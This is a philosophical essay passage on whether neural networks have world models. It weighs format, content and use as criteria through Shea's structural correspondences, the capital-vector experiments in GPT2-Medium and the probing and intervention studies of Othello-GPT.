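A one-to-one recoding leaves mutual information unchanged. Any intervention on the first network can also be reproduced in the second by decoding the activation, making the change and encoding the result. The two networks therefore match in information, use and error. But if *r* is convoluted enough, a plot of the second network's activations will look like noise, and a linear probe will recover nothing from them. If only the first network counts as having a world model, then having one depends on what researchers find easy to read.

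Harding's tests are neutral about format only if the probes are too. If researchers use only linear probes, the second network will fail at the first step. Harding treats this restriction as provisional, because the probes are meant to stand in for whatever the later layers do with the activation. Since the later layers of the second network undo the code, researchers should use probes that can undo it too.

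The recoding argument works against people who judge format by how activations look to an observer. It doesn't work against Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, who judge format by the system's own operations and could say that the two networks have the same format. A harder case needs two systems whose operations differ, such as a program that stores the coordinates of four towns and one that stores a table of the distances between them. Both may answer every question about the present layout correctly. But if someone tells them that town D has moved, the first program will change all of D's distances, while the second may change only one.

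A defender of neutrality can reply that the two programs do not act on the facts equally well if we count how they would handle new information. Suppose the table program also had a routine that recalculated all of D's distances after every move. The two programs would then give the same answers before and after any move, and it is hard to see what the table program would lack. On this view, a map-like format is a good way to build a system that handles such changes, and finding one is evidence that the system will handle them, but the format is not part of having a model.

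The dispute would matter less if good performance always required the right structure. In 1970 Conant and Ashby proved a theorem that they took to show that the simplest system that regulates some part of the world must be a model with the same structure as that part. But Li and colleagues point out that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings, so it doesn't justify inferring a neural network's structure from its success.

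Yetman's account of representation has no format condition. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. Yetman regards the four conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. They exclude a lot of incidental information. For example, a street map carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink, because its owner doesn't use the map for anything to do with ink.

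Goldstein and Levinstein offer less support for neutrality than it might seem. They survey five conditions from different theories of representation: carrying information, having causal effects, taking part in familiar patterns of reasoning, mirroring the structure of what is represented, and arising through selection. In one of their examples of causal effects, changing a model's state for "these" from plural to singular should make the model more likely to continue "I ate these" with "apple". They argue that language models meet all five conditions, so they don't have to decide whether a system that failed only the structural condition would still represent anything.

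### Structured representations and represented structure

Klein contrasts structured representations with the mere representation of structure. The sentence "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy" represents a spatial relation, but the two names don't have to stand in that relation on the page. A map of the suburbs represents the relation by placing one marker to the right of the other.

Word order in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, is an example. A transformer's core operations do not depend on the order of their inputs, so by themselves they would process the words of "cats eat mice" in any order and give the same results, shuffled in the same way. Engineers therefore add each word's position to its vector, giving something like (cats, 0), (eat, 1), (mice, 2). These pairs determine the sentence regardless of the order in which they are listed. Word order is then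 part of what the vectors represent and no longer depends on how they are arranged.

Most models that generate text also prevent each position from receiving information from later ones. Klein argues that this gives the positions an order but rules out richer arrangements such as trees, because later words can't change how the network processes earlier ones. For example, "fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant", but the network processes "To fish" identically in both sentences. Klein concludes that transformers probably have nothing richer than a list-like format. On this view, they are so versatile because they capture the structure of a domain in the content of their representations and in the operations they learn.

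If Klein is right, requiring a map-like or tree-like format would rule out world models in all such networks before anyone ran an experiment. The requirement then could not help explain why some transformers handle a domain better than others. This seems to be a better reason to reject the requirement than to deny that transformers have world models.

However, the premise is uncertain. Klein accepts that a later position could contain the whole tree up to that point, and objects only that there is no obvious mechanism for this. But researchers had already read an entire Othello board from the activation at a single position, which suggests that one position can hold a lot of structure. Millière and Buckner report that some language models add matching "binding ID" vectors to an entity and its attributes, which lets the models track which attributes belong to which entity.

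### The objection that too much would count

These conditions were designed to identify representations in general, and a world model is presumably something more. The neuron that tracks the mood of an Amazon review meets all three of Harding's criteria, if we grant that tracking mood is its function. It carries information about mood, changing its activation changes the text the network generates, and a sarcastic review might make it register the wrong mood. A state that encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular also meets the criteria, and few people would call that a model of the world.

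Yetman's discussion shows how little a system may need in order to have representations. In one example, a translator sorts English words by the pairs of letters they contain. It has never encountered "kitty", but the word shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the program translates it as *chaton*. Yetman thinks that the program plausibly represents these letter patterns. That may be reasonable, but representing letter patterns does not amount to knowing anything about cats.

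Lookup tables are a harder case. Yetman argues that they can't handle new inputs, as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. But noughts and crosses is small enough for a complete table. The game has 549,946 possible sequences of moves, including the empty sequence and unfinished games. A program could store the resulting board for each sequence and use it to find the legal moves. Every entry would carry information about the board and guide the output. An entry could also be wrong, and correcting it would fix the output. Since the table is complete, testing the program on new games couldn't reveal that it uses one. Yet Li and colleagues decline to say that this kind of program has a model of the game, and most people would probably agree with them.

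One reply is to require many interrelated contents. The mood neuron fails because it has only one. The table has plenty, but they are not interrelated. Its 549,946 sequences lead to only 5,478 different boards, so it stores each board about 100 times on average, and correcting one copy leaves the others as they were. (Whether interrelated contents must also form a globally coherent whole is a further question.)

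Experimenters can test for interrelated contents without looking at format, by studying a model's answers rather than its activations. In a 2022 experiment that Yetman describes, Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from one part of the colour spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the experimenters had paired codes and names at random. They then rotated the whole colour space, which changed every pairing but preserved the relations between colours, and the model scored 36%. This result is hard to explain by memorised pairs, so the model seems to have relied on how colours relate to one another.

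Advocates of maps may suspect that this reply makes format a requirement again. The reply requires relations only among contents, not among the vehicles that carry them. But something in the system has to keep the contents consistent with one another, and Klein counts procedures that do this as part of a format. For example, a program can store a network diagram in ordinary dictionaries if adding a link automatically adds any missing nodes. Klein calls the result a *derived format*. If every system with enough interrelated contents has some derived format, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They still disagree about whether a researcher has to identify the format before saying that the system has a model.

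The other reply is that having a model comes in degrees. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some of their conditions to a small extent and that language models meet them much more fully. The mood neuron would then be a very poor model of the world, and nobody would need to draw an exact line between having a model and lacking one.

This reply needs a scale. If the scale counts correct answers, the complete table for noughts and crosses gets the highest score. If it measures how far a change in one content carries over to the others, the table scores near the bottom. The second result is more sensible, but that scale relies on the requirement that contents be interrelated. Degrees of modelling also differ from Harding's degrees of evidence, which depend on how closely an experiment approaches the ideal intervention. A researcher can have strong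 evidence for a very poor model, such as a single neuron, and weak evidence for a rich one.

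## The view that structure counts only when the network exploits it

A third view offers another explanation of why a program with a complete table for noughts and crosses has no model of the game. Its defenders agree with the advocates of maps that internal structure matters, but only where the system relies on that structure to do something well. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, developed this view for brains, and Iwan Williams applied it to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

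### A mapping that preserves a relation

A *structural correspondence* pairs internal states with things in the world so that some relation among the states matches a relation among the things. Suppose that one number in a network's activations is 1 when the text mentions Dublin, 2 when it mentions London and 5 when it mentions Warsaw. The state with the higher number always belongs to the city further east. In Shea's notation, *f* is the mapping from states to cities, *V* is the relation "has a higher number than" and *H* is the relation "lies further east than". The correspondence holds if, for every pair of states,

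*V*(*v*₁, *v*₂) if and only if *H*(*f*(*v*₁), *f*(*v*₂)).

The two relations don't have to be of the same kind, since numbers in an activation don't lie east of one another. The correspondence also guarantees only the relation it preserves, which here is the order of the cities. The larger gap between 2 and 5 therefore doesn't by itself mean that London is further from Warsaw than from Dublin.

Each city has exactly one state, which makes this mapping an *isomorphism*. Suppose that the French name "Londres" puts the network into a fourth state, which has the same number as the state for "London", 2, but differs from it in other respects. Four states now stand for three cities, so the mapping is no longer one-to-one, but it still preserves the order, which makes it a *homomorphism*. Shea requires only a homomorphism, because a system can have two representations of the same thing. This condition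 would still exclude a network whose state for "Londres" had the number 3, because its states would represent London as east of itself.

In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley gives a different reason for preferring homomorphisms. A thermometer that moves in whole-degree steps from 0 to 100 degrees has only 101 possible heights to represent infinitely many temperatures, so the mapping can't be one-to-one. The thermometer still works well at its own resolution.

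### Almost anything corresponds to almost anything

Structural correspondences are easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman argued this in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who held that people can know at most the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection with the right number of things can have a given structure. If so, knowing the structure tells us little more than how many things there are.

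Shea illustrates the problem with a dominance hierarchy among macaques. If we pair four macaques at random with any four brain cells, we can say that one cell "outranks" another whenever its macaque outranks the other's. The cells then have the same structure as the hierarchy, whichever of the 24 possible pairings we chose. This is possible because a relation, in the least demanding sense, is just a set of ordered pairs. Four things form 16 ordered pairs, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations, and for each pairing, one of these matches the hierarchy.

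Shea points out that, by the same reasoning, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already mirrored the towns and rivers of India before the colonial Survey of India mapped them. The Survey's achievement was to draw maps on which distance on the page, a relation people can easily see, matches distance on the ground, a relation that mattered to the colonial government.

Philosophers still disagree about how much Newman's objection weakens Russell's position. Lutz (2017), in *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the objection. On one, knowledge of structure is far from trivial, because it tells people how objects are related, though not which objects they are. This defence doesn't help someone interpreting a network, who wants to know which objects the activations are about.

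Admitting only natural relations is an obvious remedy, but it still leaves too many candidates. Maley describes a scheme in which 0 degrees corresponds to a height of 12 centimetres, 1 degree to 44 and 2 degrees to 5. Someone could invent an ordering of heights that this scheme preserves, but Maley excludes it because it ignores which heights are greater than which. Excluding invented orderings deals with the macaques and the pebbles. However, the numbers 1, 2 and 5 naturally mirror the order of any three things that someone can rank, whether by longitude, rainfall or price.

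### Two tests for exploitation

Shea's solution is to ask which correspondences the system makes use of. Williams divides this into two questions.

*Causal sensitivity*, the internal condition, means that the system's processing responds to the relation among its states. Shea imagines neurons that differ slightly in colour, with the order of their hues happening to match some order in the environment. The hues represent nothing, because nothing in the brain takes a difference in hue as an input. The primary visual cortex is a harder case. Its neurons lie in an arrangement that mirrors the visual field, but researchers debate whether later processing is sensitive to where in the tissue a neuron lies. Maley reports Artiga's suggestion that the arrangement might be a by-product of how the cortex saves energy as it develops.

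*Success relevance* concerns the external side, namely whether the system does its task well because the internal relation matches this particular relation in the world. Williams supposes that, by chance, distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the brain computes with the distances among its activity patterns, the asteroids have nothing to do with how well the frog catches flies.

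Shea's main example of a correspondence that passes both tests is in the rat's hippocampus. Each place cell there fires when the rat is in a particular part of a familiar space. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, though they need not be neighbours in the tissue. Before the rat sets off towards food, the cells fire in sequences that correspond to possible routes, and evidence suggests that the rat uses these sequences to plan. If it picks the route with the shortest sequence, the plan works only because the links between cells match the distances between places. If two cells were linked even though a wall separated their places, the rat could plan a route that runs into the wall.

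The match needn't be exact, since a roughly correct set of links will still produce a nearly optimal route. The links also don't necessarily represent the property they match most accurately. Shea considers a hypothetical rat whose links match differences in light intensity more accurately than they match distances. The links would still represent distance, because distance directly explains how the rat finds its way. Similarly, the property that a probe recovers most accurately from a network's activations may not be the one they represent.

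The two tests also explain the verdict on the noughts and crosses program. It looks up one entry at a time and never uses a relation between entries, so it isn't sensitive to any structure in its table. A program that calculates distances between towns from their stored coordinates passes both tests, because it uses the relations among the coordinates and its answers get worse as the coordinates depart further from the real layout.

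### Reacting to one state or comparing two

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so one can define a relation among the calls that mirrors height. The monkeys don't use this relation, because they respond to each call without comparing it with the others. An experimenter who played the leopard call in place of the eagle call would change the monkeys' behavior, but would learn only that individual calls matter.

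Shea denies that honeybees exploit a structural correspondence when they use dances to find nectar, because a bee deciding where to fly doesn't compare one dance with another. The dances do mirror the directions to nectar, since slightly different dances indicate slightly different directions. This is useful because a bee that follows a slightly wrong dance will still fly in roughly the right direction. Shea calls such a set of signals *organized*.

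Many interventions on networks are like playing a different alarm call. Williams discusses a 2022 study in which Meng and colleagues intervened on particular activations in a language model and traced the effects on later processing. The study is good evidence that those activations matter, but it doesn't show that the model responds to relations between activations.

To test whether a network exploits the relation between activations, an experimenter has to control at least two of them. Suppose a network represents two cities by the numbers 2 and 5 along some direction, and answers that they are 3 units apart. Changing the 2 to 3 alters both the first city's activation and the gap, so a new answer could be a response to either. Changing the numbers to 3 and 6 alters both activations but leaves the gap at 3. If the network still answers 3, and its answer changes when only one of the numbers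 changes, it is probably using the gap. The test should include combinations that never occurred in training, because the network can't have memorised answers for them.

### From Poland to Warsaw by addition

Williams's main evidence that language models are sensitive to relations between activations comes from a study of how GPT2-Medium, a small language model with 24 layers, names a country's capital. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) started from a pattern in older language models, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

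A transformer passes a vector from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out the contribution of attention, which moves information between positions in the text, the step is

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *x*ᵢ + *o*ᵢ,

where *o*ᵢ is the output of the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a ranking of possible next tokens. Merullo and colleagues applied this conversion after every layer to see which token was in the lead. In one example, the prompt gave the capital of Somalia and then asked for the capital of Poland. "Poland" led from layer 15 to layer 18, and "Warsaw" led from layer 19 onwards.

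The experimenters saved the vector that the feed-forward part of layer 19 had added and tried it in a context unrelated to capitals. They gave the model strings such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which it would normally continue with "China". When they replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, "Beijing" rose to the top of the ranking.

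In a simplified example with two numbers per activation, Poland is at (2, 1) and Warsaw is at (2, 4), so adding (0, 3) to Poland gives Warsaw. Adding the same vector to China, at (7, 2), gives Beijing only if Beijing is at (7, 5). If one vector works for many countries, their capitals must lie at roughly the same offset from them, and that offset corresponds to the relation between a country and its capital.

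The experimenters repeated the intervention for other countries and for two other relations:

| Relation | Right answer ranked first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Word to capitalised word | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Verb to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

The capital's average rank rose from about 10th to about 3rd. For US states, included as a harder test, it rose from about 17th to about 4th, and the intervention had no real effect in about 20% of cases. When the intervention failed, the country's name usually stayed ranked first, though the model once gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had never firmly learned the capitals of rarely mentioned countries.

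Williams acknowledges these failures but writes that the vector produced an appropriate capital "largely irrespective of the country-name". That overstates the result, since the method ranked the right capital first about a fifth of the time. The improvement in rank is better evidence that the vector carries general information about capitals.

The effect on capitals was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model. The mechanism also appeared only for one-to-one relations, which excludes the relation between countries and their official languages, because several countries may share a language. However, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a vector for the country–capital relation that works on GPT-J in ordinary text. With this vector added, the model continued "A couple of years ago I visited Italy, and I was" with "in Rome".

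GPT2-Medium doesn't always name capitals this way. When the prompt had already stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, "Warsaw" became the top prediction at layer 16, and "Poland" was never the top prediction. The model apparently copied the answer from the prompt. Since a model can reach the same correct answer with or without relying on the offset, correct answers alone can't show that it exploits a structural correspondence.

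The experiment also leaves open whether the model compares activations. Williams speculates that when a prompt gives France and Paris as an example, the model might compute the offset between them and then apply it to Poland. That would clearly be sensitivity to a relation. But the model could have a fixed "capital" vector that it adds whenever a prompt asks for a capital. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because the experimenter supplies the vector. A more direct test would shift the activation for Paris within the prompt and see whether the model's answer for Poland shifts in the same direction.

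Even adding a fixed vector would depend on the relation in a weaker sense, since it leads from Poland to Warsaw only if Warsaw lies at that offset. This distinguishes the offset from the hues of neurons. There is a further dispute about whether a model trained only on text succeeds because the offsets match facts about countries or because they match patterns in how people write about them.

### What the medium offers and what the network uses

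Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, explains why transformers might exploit such relations more easily than some earlier networks. Attention compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. The vectors (2, 1) and (3, 4) give 6 + 4 = 10, while (2, 1) and (−1, 2) give −2 + 2 = 0. The result depends on how the two vectors relate, and the model can use it in later processing. Recurrent networks, an older type, compress the text read so far into a single vector and have no comparable operation.

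For Mallory, the states of a medium can vary along certain dimensions, but the format includes only the dimensions to which the system's operations respond. Suppose that the activation for a town is (3, 4, 0.7), and that the later layers calculate distances from the first two numbers and don't use the third. The medium has three dimensions, but the format has only two, and adding more unused numbers would enlarge only the medium.

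Mallory expects one transformer to contain several formats, because its different operations can respond to different things. Some ways of dividing text into tokens give the tokens arbitrary labels that have no meaningful relation to one another. Elsewhere, states have an *analogue* structure, in which relations among them mirror relations in the world. Mallory calls a representation *structural* only where the network computes with those relations. Klein, by contrast, thinks a transformer's format is probably no richer than a list.

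Maley rejects the distinction between analogue and structural representation. A thermometer mirrors temperature in one dimension and a map mirrors a landscape in two, but an array of thermometers spread over a region amounts to a heat map, so Maley sees no difference in kind. Maley also distinguishes a representation from the computations that operate on it. A simple wind gauge represents wind speed by how fast its head turns, and only keeps a running average. The Norden bombsight represented wind speed by the angle of a dial, and used several thousand moving parts to help calculate when to release a bomb. Maley counts both the turning speed and the dial angle as analogue representations of wind speed, regardless of how much computation follows.

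Mallory accepts Maley's case for homomorphisms but not this conclusion. In a 2023 paper, Shea also argues that organized representations, such as the bees' dances, differ from structural ones. Two heating controllers illustrate the disagreement between Maley and Mallory. One turns the heating on whenever a thermometer reads below 20 degrees. The other compares readings taken five minutes apart and turns the heating down if the room is warming quickly. On Maley's view, both controllers have the same kind of representation and perform different computations on it. On Mallory's view, only the second has a structural representation, because only it uses the relation between readings.

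If Mallory is right, format depends partly on use. The same activations could have one format for some later layers and a different format for others. Format and use are then less distinct as criteria than they first appear, because describing a network's format includes describing some of what the network does with its states.

However, Shea also requires that the relation among the states exist independently of how later processing treats them. Otherwise, a lookup table that gave similar responses to two symbols would make those symbols similar, and Newman's problem would return.

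### How the two simpler views can reply

A defender of format can say that an unused map is still a map. If a network's activations are arranged to match the geography of a country, later layers might come to use that arrangement after a little more training. Shea calls this a *potentially exploitable* correspondence and accepts that it comes in degrees. This potential gives researchers a good reason to study a map that the network doesn't use, but it concerns what the network could become. An unused paper map still has an owner who can read it, whereas only the rest of the network can use the network's activations.

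Defenders of content and use can object that requiring use makes the structural requirement unnecessary. According to Maley, Artiga finds that stricter definitions of structural representation make counterexamples harder to construct, but only by bringing in the operations that act on the structure. Shea accepts that a state can represent something without any structural correspondence, as a vervet's alarm call does, so these defenders can ask why a world model should need one.

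Shea answers that a system can do more if it exploits a structure. If a new place cell became linked to the others, its links alone could make it represent a place, even if it had never fired there. The rat could include that place in a route because its brain treats every link in the same way. A system that only responds to individual states has to learn a response to each new one. This is the free ride that maps provide, but Shea also requires the system to use it.

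To answer the objection that the links represent distance only because they carry information about it, which would make the structure redundant, Shea gives an example of structure that is useful without carrying information. Groups of neurons can spontaneously fire in repeating cycles, and a ten-stage cycle might happen to match ten stages in the life of a plant. Because the match is a coincidence, the cycle carries no information about the plant. But a brain could still use the match to work out correctly how long the plant takes to get from one stage to another.

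The hardest case for the combined view is a network that decodes scrambled coordinates and calculates distances from them in a single step. Its answers are all correct, but the only relation among its scrambled states that matches distance may be one that depends on how the later layers treat them. In that case, the network exploits no structural correspondence by Shea's condition. A network that decoded the coordinates first and then calculated the distances would meet the condition. Defenders of content and use as the criteria will say that this difference is too small to decide which network has a world model.

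A defender of the combined view could relax the condition and accept any relation that the network recovers by a systematic rule, such as a digit code with ten entries. Memorising a separate response for every pair of towns would still not qualify. But the defender would then have to decide how simple the rule must be, just as Li and colleagues must when they choose which readouts to allow.

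## What the Othello experiments show about format

These arguments can be tested on a real network, Othello-GPT. In 2022 one group of researchers concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. A year later another group read the board out of the same network with linear probes. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell calls these two studies perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models develop world models. They are also a rare case in which the conclusion about format changed even though the network was the same.

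### From lists of moves to a board

Othello is a two-player game on a board with rows A to H and columns 1 to 8. At the start, black discs occupy D4 and E5, and white discs occupy D5 and E4. Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. If Black opens with C5, for example, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5 and turns black. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

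In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token, and each token started with a random vector, so nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to B4. The main version learned from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another learned from about 140,000 championship games. Both were trained only to predict the next move, not to win.

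The main network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising whole games can't explain this, because a new network trained without any games that opened with C5 still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's activations, which are vectors of 512 numbers. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong about 20.4% of squares at the best layer, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong about only 1.7%, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network. They concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

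To test whether the network used this representation, the researchers changed its activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one square altered. They repeated this at several successive layers, because later layers would otherwise receive information about the old board. For example, changing D5 from white to black on the opening board makes C5 and D6 illegal for Black and F3 legal, while E3 and F4 stay legal. If the network's top three predictions were still C5, E3 and F4, it would have made two errors, including C5 and missing F3.

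The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 positions from legal play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. The second result is especially informative because the network can't have memorised which moves follow from a board that never occurs.

### Did the probe do the work?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats an old concern about the 2022 result, that the nonlinear probe, not the network, may have computed the board from the moves.

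In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the *control task*, which measures how much a probe can do by itself. Suppose a probe reads parts of speech from a language model's activations. The experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model can't have learned them, so a high score would mean that the probe is powerful enough to memorise them. The gap between the probe's scores on parts of speech and on random labels is better evidence about the model than the part-of-speech score alone.

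A control task for Othello could keep the same lists of moves but use an invented rule for which discs each move turns over. If a probe could recover the resulting board from Othello-GPT as accurately as the real one, the probe would be computing the invented board itself. *MetaOthello* (2026) already studies networks trained under different rules, under which the same moves produce different boards.

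Li and colleagues compared the trained network with an untrained one. The untrained network's activations preserve some information about the moves, but the nonlinear probe predicted the board poorly from them. This suggests that the probe probably couldn't replay the game by itself, although an untrained network may scramble the moves and make them harder to replay. The comparison doesn't show whether the trained network computed the whole board or the probe carried out the last step.

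*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares the accuracy of linear probes with a *floor*, the accuracy that simple features of the input already make possible, because a mediocre score can otherwise look like partial success. For Othello, these features record which player placed each disc but leave out every later change of colour. Predicting the board from these features gives 80% accuracy, while the linear probe for black, white and empty reaches 74%. On a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 is a perfect score, the probe scores (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. This result therefore gives no evidence that the network tracks changes of colour.

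The probe's score is about what it would get by identifying the empty squares and guessing the colour of the others at random. That would make it right about all of the empty squares and half of the rest, which is 53% + 47% / 2, or about 76%. Emptiness is easy to read, because a square outside the centre is empty until it appears in the list of moves.

### The same network with new labels

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the original network without retraining it. They changed only the labels. Instead of black, white or empty, their probes classified each square as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. Their best results at any layer were:

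| Labels | Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

Always choosing the most common colour for each square at that point in the game gave 61.8% accuracy. By Garg's measure, the linear probe for the new labels gets 92% of the way from the floor to a perfect score, so the moves and who made them can't explain its success.

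A simple relation between colour and ownership explains the difference between the two linear probes. For one square, let *m* be 1 if the disc is mine, −1 if it is yours and 0 if the square is empty. Let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour is then *c* = *m* × *t*, where 1 stands for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty.

A weighted sum *w*₁*m* + *w*₂*t* + *b* can't separate black from white. A disc is black when (*m*, *t*) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the weighted sums for these two cases add up to 2*b*. It is white when (*m*, *t*) is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and those sums also add up to 2*b*. Both black cases therefore can't score higher than both white cases. But a probe with a hidden layer needs only one extra operation, because

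*c* = |*m* + *t*| − 1.

The nonlinear probe may have learned something like this formula, if it could also read whose turn it was. If so, it added only an absolute value, with no knowledge of lines or trapped discs, and the 2022 result was nearly as good evidence that the network represents a board as the later linear probe's. The old labels would work even with a linear probe if researchers tested only positions with Black to move, because "mine" and "black" then refer to the same discs.

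The new labels also made interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the current player's by adding a single vector, the probe's direction for "mine" on that square, at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no edit. They also removed discs from the board by adding the "empty" vector, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

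Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same difference between the labels. In an eight-layer network, the accuracy of linear probes for black and white stayed between 75% and 76% at almost every layer, while the accuracy of probes for mine and yours rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% in the last three.

They also tested where the network uses the board. They took a game with two possible next moves, played the second, and edited one layer so that the probe's output matched the board after the first. They checked whether the network's predictions resembled those it makes after the first move. The edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers it had almost no effect, even though the probes were near their peak accuracy there. By then, the network has probably used the board to work out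 its prediction.

A one-layer network chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the larger network. But editing the board representation didn't change the small network's predictions accordingly. This shows that a network can have the board in a convenient format without using it.

### Whose categories?

One could take the relabelling to show that format depends on the observer. Nanda and colleagues give some support to this idea with the example of a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between them. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law uses squared distance. They conclude that a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

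For Othello, that conclusion overstates the observer's role. Whether a property is linearly readable depends on the activations, the type of probe and the labels. Researchers choose the probe and the labels, but the network's activations then determine the result. A linear probe could already have read whether a disc was "mine" or "yours" from Othello-GPT in 2022, and it still can't read whether a disc is black or white. The first verdict was wrong to treat a poor match with one set of labels as a general fact about the network's format.

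The new labels also describe different content. When Black opens with C5, the disc on D4 stays black, but it changes from "mine" to "yours" because the turn passes to White. Neither description determines the other unless one knows whose turn it is. Researchers therefore can't establish the format in which a network represents the board without first deciding what content it represents about each square.

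There are good reasons to think that the network's categories are close to "mine" and "yours". The legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the other player is about to move. A network that predicts moves for both players can therefore use one set of rules for "mine" and "yours", instead of the two it would need for "black" and "white". The network's attention mechanism also fits this division. Nanda and colleagues found parts of it that receive information only from every second move, and so from only one player. Hazineh and colleagues classified nearly all of the attention components in the third and fourth layers of their own network this way.

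The vector additions are stronger evidence. If the network had a fixed direction for black discs, pushing along the direction for "mine" would have the intended effect when Black was about to move and the opposite effect when White was. The average error could then be as low as 0.10 only if nearly all the test positions had the same player to move. This evidence comes from how the network responds, so it meets the standard of Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, who judge a format by a system's own operations.

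Changing labels until a probe succeeds is risky, since some contrived label would work for any network. The new Othello labels avoid this problem because the board and the player to move completely determine them.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the same network linearly represents which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction changed the predicted moves as expected, though less cleanly, with 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit. A network can therefore have more than one natural description. Since nobody can try every possible label, a failed linear probe is only weak evidence that the network's format is complicated.

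### Sixty-four facts or a board?

The linear probe consists of 64 separate readouts, one for each square, with three possible answers each. Suppose that someone shuffles the names of the squares, calling D5 "A7", A7 "G2" and so on, and makes the same change in the lists of moves, the rules and the board. If *a*ₛ is the accuracy of the readout for square *s*, the average accuracy is

(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*₆₄) / 64.

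Renaming the squares changes the order of the terms but not their sum. An accuracy of 99.6% therefore supports the claim that the activations carry a list of 64 facts, but it doesn't show that those facts have a two-dimensional layout.

The names don't give the network any information about the board's geometry either. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the link between each token and a particular square as a convention. Since every token starts with a random vector, a network trained on the renamed games would face the same task.

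Kenneth Li's essay in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, compares Othello-GPT with a crow that listens to games from a windowsill and learns to call out legal moves. The players find that the crow has arranged birdseed in a grid that matches the board. When one of them secretly rearranges the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new position.

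The crow comparison illustrates use well, but it assumes that the seeds are arranged in a grid. The crow could instead keep its seeds in 64 jars along a shelf, in no particular order. The players could still read and change the position if they had a key showing which jar stands for which square. The probe supplies such a key for the network.

Renaming the squares doesn't change the results of the interventions either, because the names of the legal moves change too. Unlike accuracy, though, the interventions show that the network must somehow connect squares in the same line, because changing the disc on D5 affects whether a player can move to C5, D6 or F3. However, these connections could be in the weights of its later layers, while the activations hold an unordered list.

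A small calculation shows how this could work. A move is legal if the new disc and another disc of the same colour have only opposing discs between them, and at least one. There are 960 ways to pair one of the 60 playable squares with another square that could hold the disc at the other end of the line. Each pair gives a rule such as "D6 is legal if D6 is empty, D5 is yours and D4 is mine". A network with 64 unrelated directions for the squares and 960 rules of this kind would always predict legal moves and would respond correctly to every edit. It would know the geometry of Othello through its rules, but its activations would be no more like a board than the jars are. (Whether the real network relies on a patchwork of local rules is a matter for the later discussion of coherence.)

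### The shape of the probe vectors

Evidence of a layout has to come from relations among the squares' representations. Li and colleagues looked for it in the weights of their probes, which include a separate vector for each square. They plotted all 64 vectors in the three dimensions along which the vectors varied most. When they joined the points for neighbouring squares, they got a recognisable grid, which The Gradient's essay describes as a "draped cloth on a ball". Probes trained on an untrained network gave a more jumbled grid.

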